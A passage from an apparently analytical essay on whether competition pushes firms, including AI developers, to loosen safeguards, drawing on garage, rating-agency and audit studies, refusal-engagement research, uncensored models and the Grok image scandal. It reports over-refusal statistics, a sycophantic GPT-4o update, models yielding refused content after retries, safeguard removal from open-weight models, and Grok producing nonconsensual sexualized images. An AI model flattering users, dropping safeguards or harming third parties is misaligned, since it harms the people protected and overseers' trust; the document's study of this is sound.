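The higher pass rates under competition were among older cars, on which cheating was easier, so better maintenance probably doesn't explain them. A mechanic can cheat by wiping the fault memory of a car's computer just before the test, but the computer then reports that some of its self-checks are unfinished. New York accepted two unfinished checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on older cars. Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that test only their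 own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's fleet. These garages have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when more garages were nearby.

Luxury cars fit the same explanation, since their owners are less likely to switch garages. More surprisingly, new garages with no competitors nearby were about one percentage point stricter than established ones, but they responded so strongly to competition that, by these estimates, they became the more lenient group once they had five rivals.

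Bennett and colleagues concede that they can't prove causation, because garages don't open in random places. Taken together, though, their results are hard to explain any other way.

### A third rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the companies pay for them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until Fitch grew into a serious competitor. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

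Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that competition lowered the quality of credit ratings, though many regulators had expected it to improve them. They compared industries where Fitch grew at different speeds. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five got a rating one step higher from the established agencies. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowers the estimate to one in nine.

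The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a better, "investment grade" rating. Where Fitch had 31%, they were 2.2 times as likely. This comparison ignores other differences between companies, and the data contain fewer than 200 defaults. With adjustments for industry, year and company finances, ratings still lost nearly two thirds of their predictive power.

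Moody's and S&P rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the company pays. A company can add a Fitch rating but can't remove a bad one from S&P, so the idea that companies moved their business to the most flattering agency doesn't fit well here. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits an honest agency stood to lose. If so, L, the loss from being seen to loosen, shrank but didn't necessarily become negative. The garages are better evidence of inversion, because strict garages lost customers.

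The wishes of the paying companies do seem to have influenced ratings, though. Ratings rose more for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Even investors may not reliably favor strict ratings, because a downgrade hurts those who already own the bond. Competition Policy International, in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, quotes a complaint that part of the ratings market "actually penalizes quality" by giving work to the agency that demands the smallest safety cushion for a top rating.

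### Conditions for inversion

However, competition generally deters corporate misconduct, according to a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023). Firms did worse in their markets after misconduct, but the effect was significant only for those with strong competitors. Firms under competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had fewer injuries.

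These findings are compatible with the New York ones. Competition lets unhappy customers switch providers, but their reasons for being unhappy vary. Becker and Milbourn point to other researchers' finding that competition improves stock analysts' work. Investors use the analysts' forecasts, pay for them indirectly, and soon learn whether they were right.

Three conditions recur in the cases where leniency paid.

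| Case | Who pays and wants leniency | Who suffers from it | Alternatives for the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Gun owners | Victims of shootings, and cities | Other gunmakers |
| Emissions tests | Drivers | People who breathe the exhaust | 1.6 other garages within 0.2 miles, on average |
| Credit ratings | Companies that borrow | Investors and others who trust the rating | Fitch, although the others publish ratings anyway |
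| Environmental audits in Gujarat, India | Factories | People exposed to the pollution | Dozens of audit firms |

Each condition changes a different part of the sum that determines L. If a payer wants leniency, their reaction (r) is negative. Victims who buy nothing have no leverage (w), however angry they are. Close substitutes make the payer's reaction stronger because switching is easy.

Customers are also more likely to reward leniency when they can tell they received it, as a driver with a pass certificate can, and when punishment is unlikely or slow. An agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the borrower has to repay it, so an overly generous rating can go undetected for a long time. New York carried out nearly 7,000 garage inspections in 2010, some undercover, but revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109.

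Even together, these factors don't guarantee a race to the bottom. The economist John Thanassoulis argues from a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. A strict gunmaker with its own loyal customers might have survived by specialising, but Smith & Wesson's customers favoured leniency.

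### Changing who chooses and who pays

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Factories used to choose and pay the auditor, and everyone involved thought the reports were worthless. Many audits cost less than collecting the samples would have. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

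The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, against an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again after a random fifth of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' more closely earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

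Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but engineers who took independent measurements found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new one. Auditors told the truth much more often when their incentives changed, so the old system hadn't simply attracted dishonest ones. In the reformed group, they still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

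The factories also responded, and their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The factories had reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They doubt that checks alone would have had much effect, since an auditor who needs to be rehired would still profit from a "reputation for leniency". Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors and limited how many years in a row an auditor could serve the same factory, but neither measure had prevented dishonest reporting.

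The fee is another reason for caution. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would accept paying nearly twice as much for an auditor they hadn't chosen. India's Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* treats auditors' independence and the strength of enforcement as open questions.

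No other industry here had such a thorough reform, but better technology seems to have helped reduce leniency in emissions testing. In one experiment, half of the failing cars could pass after their computers were reset if the rules allowed two unfinished checks. Allowing only one halved the opportunity for fraud. In the New York data, the stricter rule for newer cars almost eliminated the effect of competition, even though drivers could still choose their garage.

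Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. They switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. In 2008 Cuomo, by then New York's attorney general, got agencies to require payment upfront. That makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the borrower still decides which agency to hire. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

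Changes in the law removed much of the pressure on gunmakers to be strict. Smith & Wesson had negotiated because the lawsuits threatened to cost it more than angry customers could. By 2000, the gun industry had already persuaded 13 states to block such lawsuits by cities, and in 2005 Congress gave it broad protection nationwide. After that, gunmakers had much less to fear from the people their products harmed, but customers could still punish them just as much for being strict.

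### How far AI developers meet the conditions

Use limits most resemble the garage case. A defence buyer pays the developer, wants the limit removed and can go to a rival. The people the limit protects, such as the targets of surveillance, have no say in the contract. Misuse safeguards and content rules resemble it less, because some of the people they protect, such as parents and companies that fear cyberattacks, are also customers. No single buyer gets a better product when a developer breaks a safety commitment, although customers who want new models sooner might welcome the result.

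A pass is worth the same from any garage, but AI models differ in what they can do, so a developer with a clearly better model can refuse more requests before its customers leave. It can also cut its prices, which a New York garage can't. Both differences should weaken the incentive to be lenient. Having only a few serious competitors, however, offers little protection. In New York, the first nearby rival increased leniency the most, and in credit ratings, the growth of a third competitor was enough to increase it.

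The garages also had a clear emissions standard to apply, and passing a car that didn't meet it was fraud. There is no comparable standard for which requests a model should refuse, so a falling refusal rate could mean either that the model is helping with more harmful requests or that it is refusing fewer harmless ones.

Leniency is easier to see in a public AI model than in a garage because anyone can send the model a request and read the answer. Such tests can help reveal lenient content rules and misuse safeguards, but not lenient use limits in a confidential contract.

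The Gujarat remedy doesn't transfer to users, because no government is likely to assign people a chatbot at random. It could apply to the outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities. If a developer chooses and pays those experts, they have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors did when factories chose and paid them. Paying the experts from a central fund and assigning them at random would remove some of that pressure. But Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, and a second team could repeat a measurement with the same equipment a week or two later. Fewer people are qualified to test for dangerous abilities, and there is less agreement about what to measure, so a lenient tester would be harder to catch.

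## Users who dislike being refused

Someone whose request a chatbot refuses can paste it into another within seconds, whereas a New York driver whose car fails its emissions test can choose another garage next year. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), whose respondents were unusually keen on technology, people used an average of 2.83 platforms, and only 17.6% used just one. People also divide their work between assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found that Claude handled a third of American users' coding tasks in June 2026, although its overall share was 7%. A strict developer may therefore lose only the requests it refuses.

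### A natural experiment in refusals

Comparing users whom a model refused with users whom it answered overstates how much refusals drive users away, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness in models' answers. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another.

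For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with an identical request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. If users are refused at random, any difference between what refused users and other users do next should come from the refusal.

Few requests recur word for word, so Kireyev also compared similar ones. The method has four steps:

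- An AI judge labels the model's first answer as a refusal or not.
- Software converts the user's request into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and adds a score for how risky it is. Kireyev kept only requests with some sign of risk.
- A statistical model estimates how likely the user was to send another message after an answer and after a refusal. For one of the *Encanto* conversations, the estimates were 29% and 3%.
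- Averaging over the conversations in which the model refused, with corrections for errors in these estimates, gives the effect of a refusal on "re-engagement", meaning whether the user sends another message.

Kireyev applied this method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Some models served more than one group of users, giving 19 combinations of model and user group, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. Refusals significantly reduced re-engagement in seven of the 13 and had no clear effect in the other six.

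| Model and users | Effect of a refusal (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
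| GPT-4o-mini, risky requests | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general traffic | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky requests | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without safety training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky requests | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

When the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered, users carried on about 36–41% of the time, so a drop of 13.4 points is roughly a third of that. Adjusting for what people asked also makes a large difference. For Koala-13b, an early open-weight model, it reduces the estimated loss from 21 points to 3.

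Continuing the conversation after a refusal is weak evidence that a user is satisfied, though. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model with a clearly positive estimate, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused. Refusals may therefore annoy users more than the table suggests.

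However, refusals are rare enough that their total effect may be small. In a sample of 14,848 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o refused 540 risky requests. Each refusal makes a conversation 7.6 percentage points more likely to end early, so refusals cut short about 41 conversations, or 0.3% of the total. The effect is much larger among people who often make the kinds of requests that models refuse.

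Kireyev measured only whether a user sent the next message. A user who gives up on one request may return the next day, so the estimates don't show how many customers a developer loses for good. The conversations come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts, and they end in July 2025, so it would be risky to apply any of these figures to the models of late 2026. It would also be risky to conclude that people have stopped minding refusals. The estimates for the GPT-4 line shrink with each release, and there is no clear effect for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the table, but the intervals for the GPT-4 versions overlap and the GPT-4.1-mini data come from only 1,017 users.

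### What users vote for

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these contests and trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices.

| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
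|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did much worse than the other kind, although both leave the user without an answer. Pasch suggests that people feel judged by them. Users were far more tolerant of a warning followed by an answer, although the 38% win rate for these responses is inflated because some of the responses they were compared with were outright refusals.

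How often refusals won also depended on the request. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of those contests, compared with 11% when the tool had flagged the request. They won 15% when the request concerned illegal activity and 5% when it was sexual or violent. The sexual category contains 42 refusals, so its figure reflects about two votes. Still, the pattern suggests that users object more to content rules than to misuse safeguards.

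Even for requests about illegal activity, refusals lost user votes more than twice as often as they won them. Only the person who made the request votes, so anyone else the answer might harm has no say.

Users' votes also affect which companies can compete. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model how people choose between models that differ in quality and strictness. Strict moderation by proprietary models lets weaker open-source ones compete for risky requests. If every model had to apply the same rules, the proprietary models could gain market share. The developer of the best model might therefore lose little by being strict if its rivals had to be strict too.

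People can dislike an AI system's refusals without rating the whole system lower. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a system's responses to 18 questions. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. It refused because it lacked knowledge, so the experiment didn't directly test reactions to safety refusals. Participants liked correct answers most, then false ones, and refusals least, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Yet their ratings of the whole system at the end did not differ significantly between the groups. Only people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused, by 0.41 on a five-point scale.

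This matters for L, a developer's loss from being seen to loosen. If users judge a developer by its service as a whole, they probably react less strongly to a few refusals than the Arena votes suggest. Zou also found that users' trust in a provider depends more on their experience of using it than on its reputation. A strict developer can therefore keep users' trust by being useful, but one that quietly weakens a safeguard may lose little trust among people whose own experience hasn't changed.

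### From users' ratings to a looser model

Developers can turn users' dislike into a looser model without deciding to do so. They commonly train a reward model, a separate AI system that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. A standard formula gives each answer a score s and assumes that the odds of answer A beating answer B are

e^(s_A − s_B).

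In Pasch's data, ethical refusals had 8 wins for every 51 losses. If ties are left out, a reward model fitted to those votes would score a refusal about ln(51/8) ≈ 1.85 lower than the typical response it competed against. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to refuse less, whether or not the request was dangerous. Nahar and colleagues similarly argue that if people prefer a false answer to a refusal, training on their preferences teaches a model to guess.

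Developers can counteract the effect of users' dislike of refusals by choosing other raters or rewarding safety separately. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined six reward models, including a general-purpose model acting as a judge, and found that their scores differed. When the user's purpose was malicious, several gave flat refusals their highest score. Two scored full answers to harmful-looking requests highest, whatever the user's purpose. How much users' dislike affects the finished model therefore depends on the developer's choices in training.

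OpenAI has described a case in which it gave users' reactions too much weight. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

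OpenAI's checks before release then failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results. It began withdrawing the update three days later and said that launching it was the wrong decision.

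The episode was about flattery, but users' ratings of refusals can influence a model in the same way. It also shows that users as a group can reject behavior they reward in individual answers. People in the A/B tests liked the model, but users complained once everyone could see how it behaved. The public would find a small increase in harmful answers harder to notice, because the people who asked for those answers have little reason to complain.

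OpenAI's models have become less likely to refuse requests, at least on political and social subjects. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Users may have contributed to this, but OpenAI had also announced a policy of "intellectual freedom" in February 2025, shortly after a new US administration took office. Refusals also increased on some topics, with GPT-4.1 refusing more material about Israel from August 2025 and GPT-5 refusing text about medication abortion from September.

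Companies that build chatbots on a developer's model may add to the pressure. They usually can't change how often the model refuses, but they can switch to another developer. Kireyev's method lets them use their existing records to estimate what they lose through refusals, for about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. Kireyev warns that a company could use the results to put engagement ahead of safety, and recommends reporting the harm that refusals prevent alongside the users they drive away.

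### Refusing less without protecting less

Much of what users dislike is over-refusal, which a developer can reduce without giving up its safeguards. It can also change how the model responds when it withholds something. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 480 people, who gave 3,840 ratings. Participants read requests, each with a harmless or malicious reason for making it, and rated the responses. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone looking for material to offend people.

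Participants rated five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related help, a partial answer and a full answer. The partial answer gave general information but nothing the user could act on. Participants liked full answers best, but a partial answer lowered their opinion less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Their reason for asking made almost no difference to their ratings.

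Participants preferred a full answer even when their assigned purpose was malicious, which complicates the idea that people object only to over-refusal. But they were playing a part, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how seriously they took it. The Arena votes came from people making their own requests, and they show somewhat more tolerance for refusals of clearly harmful ones. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the anger is about unnecessary refusals, but that some users would also welcome the removal of necessary ones.

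Partial answers can mislead users. Zheng and colleagues designed theirs to be vague but seem cooperative, without indicating that anything was missing. A student with a legitimate question could assume the model had no more information. Telling users what the model left out would be more honest, but it might bring back some of the annoyance.

OpenAI adopted a related approach, which it calls "safe-completions", for GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from a professional or an attacker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on the safety of the answer instead of the request. It penalises unsafe answers according to how much harm they could do, and rewards safe ones for being helpful. The model can then explain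 a subject in general terms and withhold dangerous details. OpenAI reported that this made models more helpful and reduced the severity of their remaining safety failures.

Safe-completions can tighten a safeguard against misuse as well as loosen it. A model that must either refuse or comply will sometimes mistake a dangerous person's request for an innocent one and answer it in full. A model trained to limit the details will give that person less information. Partial answers aren't a perfect defence, however, because a patient attacker may be able to combine several that look harmless.

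Most models still refuse in ways that users dislike. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models gave no part of what the user wanted in 77% of cases and a partial answer in 4%. They gave moral reasons in 70% of refusals, the kind of refusal that did worst in Pasch's data, and offered something safer in 39%. The share of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models that included an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026. Partial answers may be rare partly because the reward models that Zheng and colleagues examined often scored them lowest.

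Explaining a refusal makes users more satisfied, but the effect is smaller when the system refuses more often. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when the system refused two questions out of 18. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could have been due to chance. A developer whose model refuses often can't make up for it with better wording and has to improve the model's judgement.

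Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how a model reasons before it answers. On harmful requests, their training rewards the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. Considering what a dangerous answer would involve should help the model tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. Their small model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size, and it resisted attacks that tamper with its reasoning. A commercial developer using this method would probably need to hide the reasoning from users, since it can contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out.

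### Why the same people want restrictions

Opinion polls suggest the public wants something very different. In October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in every one. In one survey, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

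These answers are compatible with people abandoning a chatbot after a refusal. The poll question about speed concerns how companies develop AI, which is closer to a safety commitment than to a content rule. Someone can want OpenAI to test its next model for longer and still resent ChatGPT for refusing to write a crude joke. Pollsters also question a cross-section of adults, many of whom rarely use AI, whereas Arena voters are enthusiasts.

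The same person can reasonably vote for a safeguard and also leave the company that applies it. Suppose a misuse safeguard costs each of a million users $1 a year in annoyance and saves each of them $5 by preventing attacks. Everyone is $4 better off with it. But a user who moves to a looser rival saves the $1 immediately, while the added risk is spread over everyone. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of people who move, one person's departure costs that person only a millionth of $5.

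Poll support for safety restrictions is weak evidence that users will punish a developer for loosening them. People who want a safeguard to apply to everyone can't get it by switching chatbots, so they have more reason to ask a government for it. They will mostly choose what to buy by how well a model serves them, and a looser model often serves them better.

Users' sense of what a model ought to do may also change. Zheng and colleagues found that participants' views of what was ethically appropriate depended heavily on how the model had responded, even after accounting for the purpose of the request. If this also happens outside the experiment, people who use a looser model will come to see its behaviour as normal, and a developer that later restores the restriction will seem to be taking something away.

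## Companies that advertise the absence of restrictions, and their backers

If users dislike refusals, a company should be able to attract them by promising an AI that refuses less. Several companies have tried this, and their sales and legal bills give a rough idea of what looser restrictions are worth to a developer.

### Uncensored models that cost nothing

Anyone can alter an open-weight model because its parameters are public, and hobbyists often do this to stop the model from refusing requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,471 such "uncensored" models posted on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new uncensored models appeared each month until November 2025, when a free tool made removing refusals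 much easier, and about 338 a month appeared after that.

The supply of uncensored models is a poor measure of demand for them, and 61% of the people making them had published only one. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. They had about 11,600 "stars" (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, and sexual role-play or storytelling about 6%. An AI classifier labeled a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, but nobody checked its labels by hand.

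Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models, because the models run on users' own computers, where developers can't observe their use. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR article republished by Michigan Public, describes legitimate users, such as security researchers, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an uncensored model about explosives.

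Free copies of uncensored models make it hard for companies to charge much for a lack of restrictions alone. Venice, which sells online access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist, and other hobbyists soon posted 73 repackaged copies. Venice charges 20 cents for an uncensored model to read a million tokens (fragments of words). Its catalogue of 144 models also includes restricted ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that its customers care about more than avoiding refusals.

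Nous Research, a startup that publishes open-weight models called Hermes, argues that users should decide how a model behaves. It trains its models to follow users' instructions with few refusals.

Companies that sell uncensored chatbots report very strong demand. Muah AI (2024), which runs one, announced that 85.4% of the 25,000 users who answered its survey preferred an uncensored model. The result doesn't show what the public wants, because these users had already chosen Muah AI and the survey missed almost everyone who would have avoided it. It also doesn't show what anyone would pay, because users could state a preference without spending anything.

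### A startup that sells to frustrated professionals

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sells AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026 it launched a model made by removing many of the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that Abliteration advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other AI systems. Its target customers seem to be developers who think mainstream safeguards are too sensitive, especially Anthropic's. Many of Anthropic's customers complained in June that Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

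A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they can't produce images or video. The company sells the removal of misuse safeguards but has kept two content rules, which cover material that few professional customers would want.

The company, which is selling the model, also says that the original's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". Even if that's true, the buyer starts with a weaker model than the best closed ones, which open-weight models trail by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report that NPR cites. A few months can matter in cybersecurity, where a defender with the better model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker with the weaker one finds it.

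Anthropic has since retrained its biology classifier, which removed one reason for these customers to look elsewhere. More improvements like this would leave Abliteration with only the customers that no careful developer wants to serve.

The government has done little to discourage the business. Wright reports that the federal safety checks introduced in August are voluntary and exempt open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell "dangerous capabilities without any regulation".

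### Grok as the looser chatbot

Grok is by far the largest test of loose restrictions as a selling point. Elon Musk founded its developer, xAI, in 2023 after complaining that rival chatbots were too "woke", and the company promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems rejected. xAI later added "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler, xAI withdrew an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims.

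Grok's share of the market for chatbot apps rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, according to data from the firm Apptopia cited in Nolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% over the same year. But Google's Gemini, which doesn't advertise loose restrictions, rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, a gain of 10.5 points compared with Grok's 13.6. Grok's app was also new at the start of 2025, and Musk could promote it to everyone on X, his social network.

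Grok has earned less per download than at least one stricter rival. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* estimates that Grok's app earned $0.89 per download and Claude's $2.69, the most of any chatbot it compared. Grok had many more downloads, however, and earned almost as much in its first year as ChatGPT did in its own. These figures don't show how much people would pay for looser restrictions, because Claude and Grok differ in many other ways.

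### The image scandal of early 2026

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. People on X began replying to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results in public. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of similar images on the message board 4chan.

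Virginia's attorney general later blamed deliberate choices by xAI. According to the state's lawsuit, described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. The lawsuit also says most major developers had built their products so that they could not make sexualized images at all.

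xAI had loosened two kinds of restriction at once. A rule against nudity in invented scenes is a content rule. Preventing people from undressing a real woman without her consent is closer to a misuse safeguard, because the harm falls on someone who never used the product. Most of the outrage concerned the second.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and the Philippines soon followed. All three restored access by February 1, after the company promised changes. The Jerusalem Post reported that investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were still going on in late April, and that US lawmakers had demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. Apple evidently kept distributing Grok, because it was the ninth most downloaded app on Apple's store that January, its first time in the top ten, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*.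 The Pentagon announced during the scandal that it would adopt Grok.

xAI made its changes in stages. On January 9 it stopped Grok from posting images on X for users who weren't paying, which in Virginia's view "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14 it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X into revealing clothes. According to the lawsuit, users could still do this through Grok's separate app and website. In March the company restricted the image tool there to paying subscribers too.

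Musk didn't give up on permissiveness in general. In March he said that Grok's image tool would allow whatever an R-rated film allows, PC Gamer reported. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. Suing people who misuse a tool lets a company keep restrictions loose for everyone else, but the lawsuit comes after the victim's picture has spread.

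### Whether the scandal cost xAI its users

AIgazine and Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reported Similarweb figures on Grok's audience during these months, and Social Media Today reported some from AppMagic. The firms count differently, so the two download figures for January don't match.

| Month | Change to Grok's image tools | Audience |
|---|---|---|
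| December 2025 | Open to everyone | 47 million monthly users, 11 million downloads |
| January 2026 | Partly restricted on X | 60 million monthly users, 16 million downloads (Similarweb) or over 20 million (AppMagic), second among chatbot apps by daily users |
| March 2026 | Paying subscribers only, on the app and website | 13.9 million daily app users |
| April 2026 | No major change | 12.2 million daily app users, 8.3 million downloads (AppMagic), fifth among chatbot apps |

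Grok gained users at the height of the scandal and lost them after xAI restricted the image tools. The looser restrictions may have attracted people, but other explanations also fit. January was Grok's fourth consecutive month of growth, so part of the rise would probably have happened anyway, and free image editing was a popular new feature in its own right. The later restrictions also raised the price of making any image in the United States from nothing to at least $10 a month, so some people who left in April may simply have wanted to make harmless images for free.

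Rivals were improving too. Claude's daily app users rose from 16 million to 23 million between March and April. Grok still had 83.5% more daily app users in April 2026 than a year earlier.

It is safest to conclude only that public anger in January did not drive away more users than xAI gained. There is therefore no sign that being seen to loosen restrictions hurt the company with this audience.

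Other audiences did cost xAI money. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February and filed to go public that spring. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about sexualized images. *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (The Star, 2026) reports that SpaceX also warned it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into such images.

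Revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zeff and Dave. Advertising sales fell by $100 million, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. If looser restrictions caused both changes, the company would be $77 million a quarter better off before costs, and would need more than a year and a half to earn back the $500 million reserve. The effect on either figure could be far smaller, because many subscribers pay for X, not Grok, and the reserve also covers other disputes.

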